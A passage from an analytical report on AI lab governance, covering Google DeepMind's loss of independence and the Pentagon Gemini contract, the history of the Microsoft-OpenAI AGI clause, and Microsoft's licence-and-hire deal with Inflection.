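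A DeepMind spokesperson played down the setback, saying that the lab had explored different structures "within the Alphabet group" over the years and that it still had "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support. This was probably true of daily life at the lab in 2021, when DeepMind still had its own name, offices, leaders and research agenda. But Google had refused to give up the power to change any of these, and it used that power two years later.

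### The merger with Google Brain

Google had a second AI lab, Google Brain, which it had built in-house in California. Brain's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models, but OpenAI was the first to turn it into a hugely popular product. In late 2022, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). On 20 April 2023, it merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind to speed up its AI work (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*).

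Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, and Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became its chief scientist. In one way DeepMind had won, because its founder, Hassabis, now ran all of Google's most important AI research, including work on Gemini, the family of models used in Google's products. A spun-out DeepMind would not have had as much influence over what Google did with AI.

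The merger also made a separation nearly impossible. Researchers from both labs built Gemini together on Google's chips, so nobody could list the technology that belonged to DeepMind alone. This joint work also made the founders' ban on military use of DeepMind's technology harder to apply, because Google can argue that Gemini is a Google model.

Google tied the unit more closely to its product business in June 2025. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took on the new post of Google's chief AI architect, reporting directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Pichai no longer had to go through Hassabis to reach him.

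### Hassabis's case for influence from inside

Hassabis came to think that he had been too hopeful about legal structures, and in Mallaby's account he now believes that trust and a say in decisions do more to protect safety than a formal board or charter could. His experience gave him some reason to think so. DeepMind's ethics council met once, at SpaceX, and at least one of its members later started a competitor. The founders then spent six years on term sheets that came to nothing. OpenAI had the kind of nonprofit board that DeepMind's founders had wanted, but when that board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it had to take him back within days.

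A more general argument also supports his position. Contracts cover the dangers that people can imagine when they sign. A trusted executive can respond to a new danger as soon as it appears, for instance by delaying a model or moving researchers onto safety work, without first having to prove a breach. Colleagues may also stop sharing information with executives who constantly try to use a veto. A lab that leaves its parent has no say in how the parent uses AI afterwards.

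But this kind of influence is personal and lasts only as long as the insider keeps the job and the parent company's confidence. It is also hard for outsiders to check. They cannot know whether the insider prevented a harm that never happened, and the insider can always say that a harm that did happen would otherwise have been worse. An insider who objects too often may lose the parent company's confidence, and so is constantly tempted to save objections for more important occasions.

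Hassabis does not seem to want trust alone to govern the industry. In July 2026 he called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers, to oversee frontier labs from within the US government, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. His doubts seem to be about boards inside a company, which the company can ignore or abolish, and do not apply in the same way to a regulator.

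### The end of the weapons and surveillance pledge

The fate of Google's promises on weapons and surveillance is the clearest test of influence from inside the company, because Hassabis had cared about the issue since before the sale. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, the founders' original condition was a ban on using DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". In 2018, Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind signed a public pledge to take no part in developing or using lethal autonomous weapons.

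Google made its own promise in the same year, publishing a set of AI Principles that said it would not build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. The principles came after Google decided not to renew Project Maven, a contract under which it helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. Hundreds of employees had signed a letter against the work and several had resigned (Nolan, 2026).

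These principles covered the whole company, so they were broader than a promise about DeepMind alone. But they were Google's own policy. Nobody outside the company had a contractual right to enforce them, and Google could change them by publishing a new version.

Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles on 4 February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, Google's *Responsible AI*, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on aims including national security. Transformer reports that he later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". A year after the change, Google (2026) wrote that the updated principles still guided its work.

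Hassabis may have changed his mind. Much had happened since 2014, including Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and many people who once opposed military AI now think democracies need it. If he did change his mind, Google did not overrule him, and his influence had the effect he wanted. Staff who had joined because of the earlier promise were no better off, though, because they had been relying on his opinion to stay the same. If he instead disagreed and signed anyway, his influence within Google was not enough to save a commitment he had made publicly. A contract with an outside trustee would have helped in either case, because Google would have needed the trustee's consent to drop the ban.

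One can defend the change to the principles, but his claim that they had not changed is hard to accept. The old text ruled out two kinds of work by name and the new text does not.

### The Pentagon contract and the staff's response

Google's pledge left room for a good deal of military business, and the company was selling AI to the Israeli government well before it dropped the pledge. Google and Amazon have supplied that government with cloud computing since 2021 under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), Google's part includes AI tools for Israel's military and its main weapons manufacturers. In May 2024, around 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts (*Google DeepMind staff call for end to military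 contracts*).

In April 2026 Google went further and agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan reports that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by declaring it a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products.

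"Any lawful purpose" leaves the limits to the law and to the government lawyers who interpret it, and American law does not ban autonomous weapons outright. The classified setting also makes supervision harder. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter to Pichai against the deal. They argued that Google could neither see nor stop harmful uses on networks with no connection to the public internet, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. About two-fifths of the signatories came from DeepMind, whose staff did most of the organising. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed by name.

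Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, had tried to influence the contract before Google signed it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, he describes writing a framework of red lines and oversight rules for government contracts, and says experts in military and surveillance law reviewed it. He raised his concerns over lunch with Dean, who had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Senior managers were then insisting that Google would not give in to the Pentagon. When nobody replied about the framework, Turner sent it to Hassabis. By his account, management did not address the proposal until Google had signed the deal. He resigned in June.

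Turner is an interested witness, and he warns that readers cannot verify his account of private conversations. The Pentagon might also have rejected his framework if Google had proposed it, an objection he addresses in an appendix. His story is still useful evidence about influence from inside the company, because he did what the theory recommends. He stayed, worked through senior colleagues and offered a concrete alternative, but he had no right to an answer. Hassabis may have raised the same concerns with Pichai in private, but the reported terms show little sign of it. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

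DeepMind's British staff then sought more formal power through unions. On 5 May they asked the company to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite. The Communication Workers Union said the staff wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Nolan (2026) noted in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that theirs would be the first union at a frontier AI lab. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's state conciliation service. By August the two sides were disagreeing about which employees a union would represent.

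Winning recognition might not give the staff what they want. In Britain, a union that an employer refuses to recognise can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order the employer to bargain, but only over pay, hours and holidays. Google would have to agree separately to negotiate over military customers. The union's main strength would be the threat of a strike by people who are hard to replace, but British law allows strikes over working conditions more readily than strikes over a company's choice of customers.

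Others have left. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned over the military contracts in June. In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had worked on routing power through electrical grids, resigned over the contracts with the United States and Israel. Earlier in the year she had told Bloomberg that the company encouraged worried staff to trust the leadership, "but it's all left very broad". The BBC spoke to several more people who had resigned from DeepMind, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that others were preparing to leave.

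Independence would have given DeepMind's leaders the right to refuse the Pentagon, but they might not have used it. OpenAI has never belonged to a platform company, and it signed. Anthropic refused, and as a result lost a large customer and faced a long legal fight. An independent DeepMind would also have borne the full consequences of refusing. Inside Google, its leaders had no right to refuse, and in 2026 neither the founders' original condition nor staff protests stopped the deal. Protest had worked in 2018 without any formal right behind it, when Google was less committed to military work and its managers were more afraid of losing people.

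### Who runs DeepMind in late 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Google did not appoint a new chief executive for the lab.

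Pichai's message to staff describes Hassabis's job as chair as staying close to the lab's leaders and "advising across models and research". *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, mentions no board for him to chair and no decision that needs his consent. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to focus on the big picture as AGI came near, and that he would work closely with Pichai on strategic questions about it. He therefore still takes part in strategic discussions, arguably at a higher level than before, but other people now run the lab.

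Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step" in a longer trend. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu, who works in California, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. Peers argues in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. Hassabis supported this view in his own note, writing that Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues had been responsible for the Gemini models "for a while". If Peers is right, Hassabis had less operational control during the Pentagon negotiations than his title suggested.

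Either way, Google has published no contract that guarantees the autonomy it describes, and Pichai can reorganise the unit again.

Dean left Google on the same day to start Discovery Loop with several colleagues, including Oriol Vinyals, a vice president at DeepMind. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Google will invest in it and supply its cloud computing, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Dean told the New York Times that the new company might make decisions not purely in its financial interest. This arrangement is fairly close to what DeepMind's founders had asked for, which was a separate company with a public purpose and Google's money. Google could agree to it much more easily for Dean, because he was starting a new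 company and leaving Gemini behind.

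## Licences that end on a trigger: Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 but has never acquired it. OpenAI kept its own board and ownership of its technology, so Microsoft had to get by contract what Google got by buying DeepMind. For most of the partnership, a trigger clause limited Microsoft's rights. Such a clause starts or ends a right when a stated event occurs, in this case the arrival of AGI. The companies rewrote the clause several times, and little or nothing of it remained after April 2026.

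### How a trigger clause works

Many licences end on an event such as a missed payment or a bankruptcy, which happens on a particular day and leaves a record. The arrival of AGI has no such date, which was also a weakness of DeepMind's agreement with Google. The drafters can choose a measurable substitute, such as a test score or a sum of money, but the licence then ends when that threshold is reached, whether or not anyone would call the result AGI.

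Whoever declares the event has a strong position, even if the other side can sue. A lab that decides alone can declare AGI, or threaten to, when it wants to be free of its partner. The licensee can reply that the system does not meet the definition, or that the lab acted in bad faith, since American law generally reads a duty of good faith into contracts. But a lawsuit could take years, and in the meantime neither company would know whether the licensee could use the newest model in its products. If the declaration needs the licensee's agreement, the licensee can keep its rights by refusing. An outside panel avoids both problems if it is independent and can examine the lab's unreleased models.

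The contract also has to specify what the licensee keeps. Ending every right at once would force the licensee to withdraw products that its customers use daily. A milder clause lets it keep the models it already has but denies it later ones, which matters little at first and more as the old models become outdated. The mildest version ends only exclusivity, so the lab can license the same technology to the licensee's rivals.

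### Pre-AGI technology and the $100 billion test

In July 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion and would become its exclusive cloud provider. Co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed a lot of capital for computing power, but that building a product to pay for it would change the lab's focus. OpenAI would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology".

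The deal therefore excluded AGI from the start, which is not quite the same as ending the licence when AGI is achieved. Later accounts blur this difference. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, says Microsoft's commercial rights would become void once OpenAI achieved AGI. Slashdot's *What is AGI?*, which summarises press reports from 2025, describes a narrower power to limit Microsoft's access to future technology. The narrower version fits the 2019 announcement better. It would have let Microsoft keep selling products built on older models while OpenAI kept the new ones.

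The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The 36-page agreement defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", The Verge reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The wording comes almost unchanged from OpenAI's 2018 charter. It suits a mission statement better than a contract, because a court would have had to decide whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, and whether the system must do physical work. Brockman's announcement had defined AGI differently, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one human, so a model might well meet only one of the two definitions.

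Until October 2025, only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the for-profit subsidiary dealing with Microsoft. The nonprofit's directors could therefore withhold the next version of the technology Microsoft was building products on.

In 2023, the year Microsoft invested another $10 billion, the two companies agreed to tie the definition of AGI to profits. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in all. The Information reported this in December 2024, in a passage that Willison quotes. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the profit requirement supplemented the older test, so a system would also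 have had to outperform people at most valuable work.

The $100 billion figure came from OpenAI's structure, which capped investors' profits and reserved the rest for the nonprofit. The 2023 definition let Microsoft keep its access until OpenAI could afford to pay it and the other early investors in full. That term is sensible for an investor, but it has little to do with how capable or dangerous a model is. A lab could build a system that outperformed scientists in every field and still be far from $100 billion of profit because of high computing costs or cheap competitors.

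OpenAI would only have needed systems that could earn the money, even if they had not yet earned it. Its board could have used a forecast to claim that it had such systems, and Microsoft could have disputed every assumption in it. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the claim would have been hard to make soon.

Reports conflict on whether the 2023 deal already gave Microsoft rights to AGI. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would have access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a similar point in court about the 2023 terms. But Piedmont Exedra, covering the same day of testimony, reported that Microsoft's initial agreements gave it no interest in post-AGI technology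 and that it gained one in the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 terms supports this second account, because it presents the rights to post-AGI models as new.

### The expert panel of October 2025

By 2025 OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft over its plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The talks were acrimonious, partly because the companies could not agree on what AGI meant. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Slashdot, reported that OpenAI's executives believed they were close to declaring AGI. In February Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed self-declared AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

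Microsoft and OpenAI signed a non-binding memorandum in September, which Microsoft (2025) announced without giving any terms, and a binding agreement in October. Under the October agreement, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI still had to make the declaration, so the panel could reject a claim but could not start the process. The panel mainly protected Microsoft, because OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early. A verified declaration would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights.

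The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that neither company disclosed who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. They also did not publish a definition of AGI. If the $100 billion test still depended on the cap on investors' profits, it would have needed rewriting anyway, because the restructuring replaced Microsoft's capped share of profits with a stake of roughly 27%.

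The panel had less to decide than OpenAI's board previously had, because many of Microsoft's rights would now continue after AGI. The table sets out the October terms and the changes the companies announced in April 2026. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and an API lets other companies' software use a model.

| Subject | October 2025 terms | Announced change in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Microsoft has rights through 2032, including to post-AGI models; exclusive until AGI | **Changed:** still through 2032, but non-exclusive |
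| Research methods | Rights end when the panel verifies AGI, or after 2030 if that comes first | None mentioned |
| Weights, architecture, and code for running and fine-tuning models | Microsoft "retains" its rights; no separate end date | None mentioned |
| Consumer hardware | Microsoft has no rights | None mentioned |
| Sale of OpenAI's API | Exclusive to Azure until AGI | **Changed:** OpenAI can sell on any cloud |
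| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | End when the panel verifies AGI | **Changed:** continue through 2030, up to a total cap |

OpenAI defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". With the weights and code listed in the third row, Microsoft can run an existing model and adapt it to new products, but it needs the research methods to build the next model. Microsoft could therefore still lose, if AGI was reached, the right most likely to help it do without OpenAI.

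The published terms leave unclear when several of Microsoft's rights end. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft's IP rights were exclusive "until" AGI and also that its rights to models and products ran through 2032. These statements are consistent if AGI would have ended only the exclusivity, which is probably what the companies meant. OpenAI gave no end date for the rights to weights and code. According to an Ars Technica report, *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, those rights would end once the panel confirmed AGI, but OpenAI's wording excludes weights and code from the research IP to which that limit applies. The rights to both more likely run through 2032, like the rights to models, since a licence to a model is worth little to a company that cannot use the model's weights.

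It is less clear when Microsoft's rights to models that OpenAI uses only internally end. OpenAI counted "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as research IP, yet it excluded model weights from research IP, and a model consists of its weights. Microsoft could argue that it keeps its rights to the weights of an unreleased model, while OpenAI could argue that the whole model falls under the earlier end date. This could matter a great deal, because labs often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. OpenAI also attached "appropriate safety guardrails" to Microsoft's use of post-AGI models without explaining who would set them.

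Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which implies that the earlier contract had restricted it. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone declared AGI, its models would be subject to computing-power thresholds. These were probably ceilings, and OpenAI said they were far above the computing power used to train the leading models at the time. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

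### Microsoft's access to OpenAI's staff, decisions and profits

Nadella testified in Musk's lawsuit on 11 May 2026, a week before the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. His testimony and the documents shown with it describe Microsoft's influence in much more detail than the companies' announcements do.

Microsoft obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and later one for every ten OpenAI employees, according to Piedmont Exedra. That would be 500 people at a company of 5,000. Luciano-Adams describes the ratio as one in ten of OpenAI's engineers, which would be fewer people. Engineers who work beside OpenAI's researchers can pick up research know-how, which they would keep even after a trigger clause ended Microsoft's licence.

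Microsoft also had a right to take part in "major decisions" that affected how OpenAI sold its technology. The trial reports do not make clear whether Microsoft could only comment on these decisions or could also block them, which would make them reserved matters requiring its consent. Even a right to comment gives an investor early warning, and OpenAI had good reason to avoid offending a company that supplied its chips.

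Nadella justified this access by citing Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI. He testified that Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. GeekWire reported that he called the decision a "one-way door" and said Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core IP development. In an internal email in April 2022, he had compared the deal to IBM's early partnership with Microsoft on personal computers and written that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft.

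In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo that projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment in OpenAI, about seven times the money. Microsoft would stop receiving a share of the profits once it reached that target, but the target was to rise by 20% a year from 2025. Four increases would take it to about $191 billion. If the 2023 definition of AGI tracked the growing sum owed to investors, OpenAI would have had to meet a higher threshold every year.

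David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, compared Microsoft's target with the nonprofit's. Luciano-Adams reports that OpenAI would have had to make $275 billion to pay all its investors' targets, and that the nonprofit's share of that was $6.08 billion, or about 2.2%. The yearly increases would also have reduced whatever was left for the nonprofit. Nadella answered that the return could just as easily have been zero. That is a fair point, since few investors in 2019 would have put $1 billion into a research lab without a product. But Microsoft took its largest stake in 2023, when ChatGPT was already popular and the risk was lower.

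### Which of these rights are common

Some of Microsoft's rights are normal for partnerships between platform companies and labs. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, used its power to demand confidential documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), compares Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI to Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff removed or anonymised many details, and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership had a given term.

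All three platform companies received large financial stakes and rights to revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic committed to spend much of the investment on their partners' clouds. Press reports had described Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic as non-voting, so a platform company can invest billions in a lab without getting a vote. More than one partnership gave the platform company access to core technology, such as models, training methods or source code, and in some cases the right to test or sell it. More than one also restricted the lab's dealings with other cloud companies.

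The stronger forms of influence seem to be less common. The FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the platform company's executives consult with or advise the lab, at least one gave the company advance notice of important decisions, and at least one let the partners exchange employees. One company called embedded staff "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about IP and technology. At least one platform company could see the outputs of the lab's models and planned to train its own models on them. Nadella's testimony shows that Microsoft had both embedded staff and a say in decisions, but not whether Amazon or Google had anything similar.

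The platform companies wanted this access partly to compete with their partners later. One described its partnership internally as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Another document, which the FTC quoted when releasing the report, expressed the hope of learning "the 'art' of refining and reinforcing these types of models". During the crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

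A lab that wants to leave faces practical obstacles as well as contractual ones. OpenAI's public code suggests that it was still moving to Azure in December 2020, seventeen months after agreeing to do so, and leaving could take as long. Platform companies usually influence labs through money, access and dependence, none of which requires owning the lab. The FTC staff's list of key terms has nothing like the AGI clause, which was an unusual attempt to limit the rights that the other terms gave.

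### The Amazon deal and the end of the clause

OpenAI's need for more computing power and more customers soon conflicted with Microsoft's exclusive rights. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Amazon announced a deal under which Amazon planned to invest $50 billion. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would become the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI would also use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026).

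Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement on the same day to explain how this fitted their own contract (OpenAI, 2026). They said that Microsoft's licence remained exclusive and that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Azure would remain the only host for stateless APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests. This included stateless requests that came from OpenAI's work with Amazon. Frontier itself would also run on Azure.

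The statement left room for argument, since an agent that works on a task for hours has to remember what it has done, and a service for agents is therefore not obviously stateless. Amazon would have wanted to run such services on its own machines, and the companies could have disagreed about which part of each service belonged on Azure. According to Foley, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal, but it did not sue.

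On 27 April the two companies amended their agreement again. OpenAI can now sell all its products on any cloud, although they appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026).

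Willison and Foley both concluded from that last phrase that the AGI clause was gone. They are right about the payments and about exclusivity, which Microsoft has given up. Their conclusion is less certain for research methods. Under the October terms, Microsoft's right to these would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, and the April announcement mentions neither the right nor the panel. The companies may have dropped both or left this part of the October agreement in force.

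Microsoft had strong reasons to want the clause gone. It had built OpenAI's models into its Copilot assistants and sold them through Azure, and it could not plan those businesses confidently while OpenAI could change the terms by declaring AGI. The October agreement had already secured Microsoft's access to models through 2032. The April amendment secured OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) puts these at a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, and The Information reported that they are capped at a total of $38 billion, according to GeekWire. If only future payments count towards the cap, OpenAI will reach it after earning about $190 billion in revenue.

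Microsoft lost less by giving up exclusivity than it would have a few years earlier. It had begun working with Anthropic, which the analyst David Berry told Foley was arguably now the industry leader. Another analyst, Wes Miller, thought the change might ease regulators' concern that Microsoft was locking in customers. Microsoft also stood to gain from OpenAI's sales on other clouds. OpenAI's commitments made up 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion, and OpenAI was more likely to pay if it had more customers. According to the February statement, the revenue share had always covered income from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud companies, so Microsoft would also earn money from OpenAI's sales to Amazon's customers.

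OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon without a legal dispute. It may also have wanted simpler obligations before its public share offering, for which it filed confidentially in June. Investors would find a capped payment with a fixed end date easier to value than one that depended on an unpublished definition. The reach of Microsoft's IP rights had also caused problems for OpenAI before, reportedly including in its failed attempt to buy Windsurf.

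The technology writer M.G. Siegler thinks OpenAI gave up the clause in exchange for Microsoft letting it sell models on AWS. The timing is consistent with this, because AWS was holding an event the next day. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, publicly welcomed the announcement. The companies have not described their negotiations, and the cap on payments was probably also part of the deal.

### Mission protection or bargaining tool

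The case that the clause protected OpenAI's mission rests mainly on the clause's first version. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with a small commercial arm, and its stated purpose was to ensure that AGI benefited everyone. If AGI were as valuable as OpenAI's founders expected, a licence that covered it would have given much of that value to Microsoft's shareholders. Brockman told Fortune in 2019 that licensing was meant to pay for building AGI, and excluding AGI from the licence was consistent with that. The definition of AGI came from OpenAI's charter, and the nonprofit's board decided when it applied. Microsoft accepted these terms when OpenAI badly needed its money, so OpenAI must have cared enough about the terms to insist on them.

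Even the first version of the clause would have protected the mission only in part. It would have kept AGI from Microsoft, but none of its known terms would have stopped OpenAI from selling AGI directly or licensing it to Amazon. The public benefit would have depended on what OpenAI's board did with the technology. Nadella acknowledged in court that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, so it is doubtful that the nonprofit could have managed such a technology on its own.

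The 2023 definition is much harder to explain as mission protection. A board worried about a dangerous or socially disruptive system would want to act when the system appeared, rather than wait until it could earn $100 billion. Tying AGI to investors' returns protected the investors. The profit test arguably also served the nonprofit, because further profits would go there once the test was met. However, the same contract let the investors' targets grow by 20% a year, which could have delayed those profits for a long time.

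OpenAI's conduct also suggests that the clause was a bargaining tool, since OpenAI never used it to keep a model from Microsoft. Siegler argues that the clause gave OpenAI power over Microsoft by letting it threaten to withdraw its technology. OpenAI's executives raised the prospect of AGI during the 2025 negotiations, yet The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* notes that in August of that year Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". OpenAI then accepted a panel, and Microsoft supported its restructuring. Six months later OpenAI gave up most of what remained of the clause and gained access to Amazon's customers.

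A right can serve a mission and still be useful in negotiations, and OpenAI may sincerely believe that money from Amazon advances its mission more than a disputed definition of AGI would. Most likely, the founders wrote the clause to protect the mission, and their successors and partners came to treat it as a commercial term once there was a large business to divide. Nothing in the clause's published history suggests that anyone else could have prevented this change. OpenAI held the right and could give it up with Microsoft's agreement, and their announcement of the April amendment mentions no consent from an outside body.

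## Hiring the team and licensing the technology instead of buying the company

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI gave it a licence to OpenAI's technology and let its engineers work alongside OpenAI's researchers. In March 2024 Microsoft took over most of the work of another lab, Inflection AI, by licensing its technology and hiring its staff instead of buying the company. Google and Nvidia have since made similar deals. These licence-and-hire deals can move a lab's technology and people to a platform company without transferring any promises the lab made about its mission.

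### How the deal works

The platform company negotiates a licence with the startup's board. The licence usually covers the weights, code and patents as they exist at signing. It is usually non-exclusive, so the startup still owns everything and can license it to others. Since a rival could buy the same right, a fee of hundreds of millions of dollars makes more sense as payment for the team.

The platform company then offers jobs to the founders and researchers it wants, and they resign and sign new contracts. Without the startup's consent, they would face the same legal risks Hassabis and Suleyman faced when they planned to leave Google. In a licence-and-hire deal, the startup agrees not to sue, and the licence lets its former employees keep using what they know.

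The licence fee goes to the startup, because the platform company has not bought the shareholders' shares. The board can pay it out as a dividend or use it to buy back shares. Many startups' charters require a payout to investors, in a fixed order, after a sale or an exclusive licence of substantially all the assets. A non-exclusive licence falls outside that wording, so the board may have more freedom over who gets paid and how much.

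The startup keeps its name, products, remaining staff and contracts, along with its debts and any lawsuits. Its shareholders still elect its directors, who can refuse the platform company anything the licence does not grant. But most of the people who could build its next model now work for the platform company, and the technology the startup still owns soon goes out of date.

### Microsoft and Inflection

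Mustafa Suleyman founded Inflection in March 2022 with Karén Simonyan, who became chief scientist, and Reid Hoffman. Hoffman had earlier pledged $1 billion to DeepMind's plan to leave Google. Inflection trained its own models and offered a free chatbot, Pi, designed to be a supportive companion. It raised $1.3 billion in 2023 at a valuation of $4 billion, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*. BNN Bloomberg (2024) put the total raised at more than $1.5 billion and listed Microsoft, Nvidia and Bill Gates among the backers.

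On 19 March 2024 Nadella (2024), in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, told Microsoft's staff that Suleyman and Simonyan were joining to form a new organisation, Microsoft AI. Most of Inflection's 70 employees went with them. The fullest account of the terms is a decision by Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), although the published version leaves out the sums. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft made the job offers and signed four agreements:

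- a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's IP as it stood on the date of signing;
- a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims over the hiring;
- a larger line of credit for Inflection, with fewer restrictions on how it could spend the money;
- a transition agreement, under which some of the people Microsoft had hired would give Inflection technical support.

Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and about $30 million for the waiver, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*. The licence fee was less than a sixth of Inflection's valuation the year before. Even so, Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024) reported that Greylock, Dragoneer and some other investors would get back 1.5 times their investment. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* gives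 two rates, $1.10 and $1.50 per dollar invested, and explains that Inflection would add its own cash to Microsoft's payment. Even the lower rate on $1.5 billion of investment would require $1.65 billion, $1 billion more than Microsoft paid. Unless Inflection left out some backers, it must have given investors most of the money it had raised to build models.

Hoffman sat on the boards of both companies and was a partner at Greylock, one of the investors that got paid. A director in that position would normally stay out of both boards' decisions on the deal. His interests were hard to separate because Greylock benefited from the price that one of his companies paid the other.

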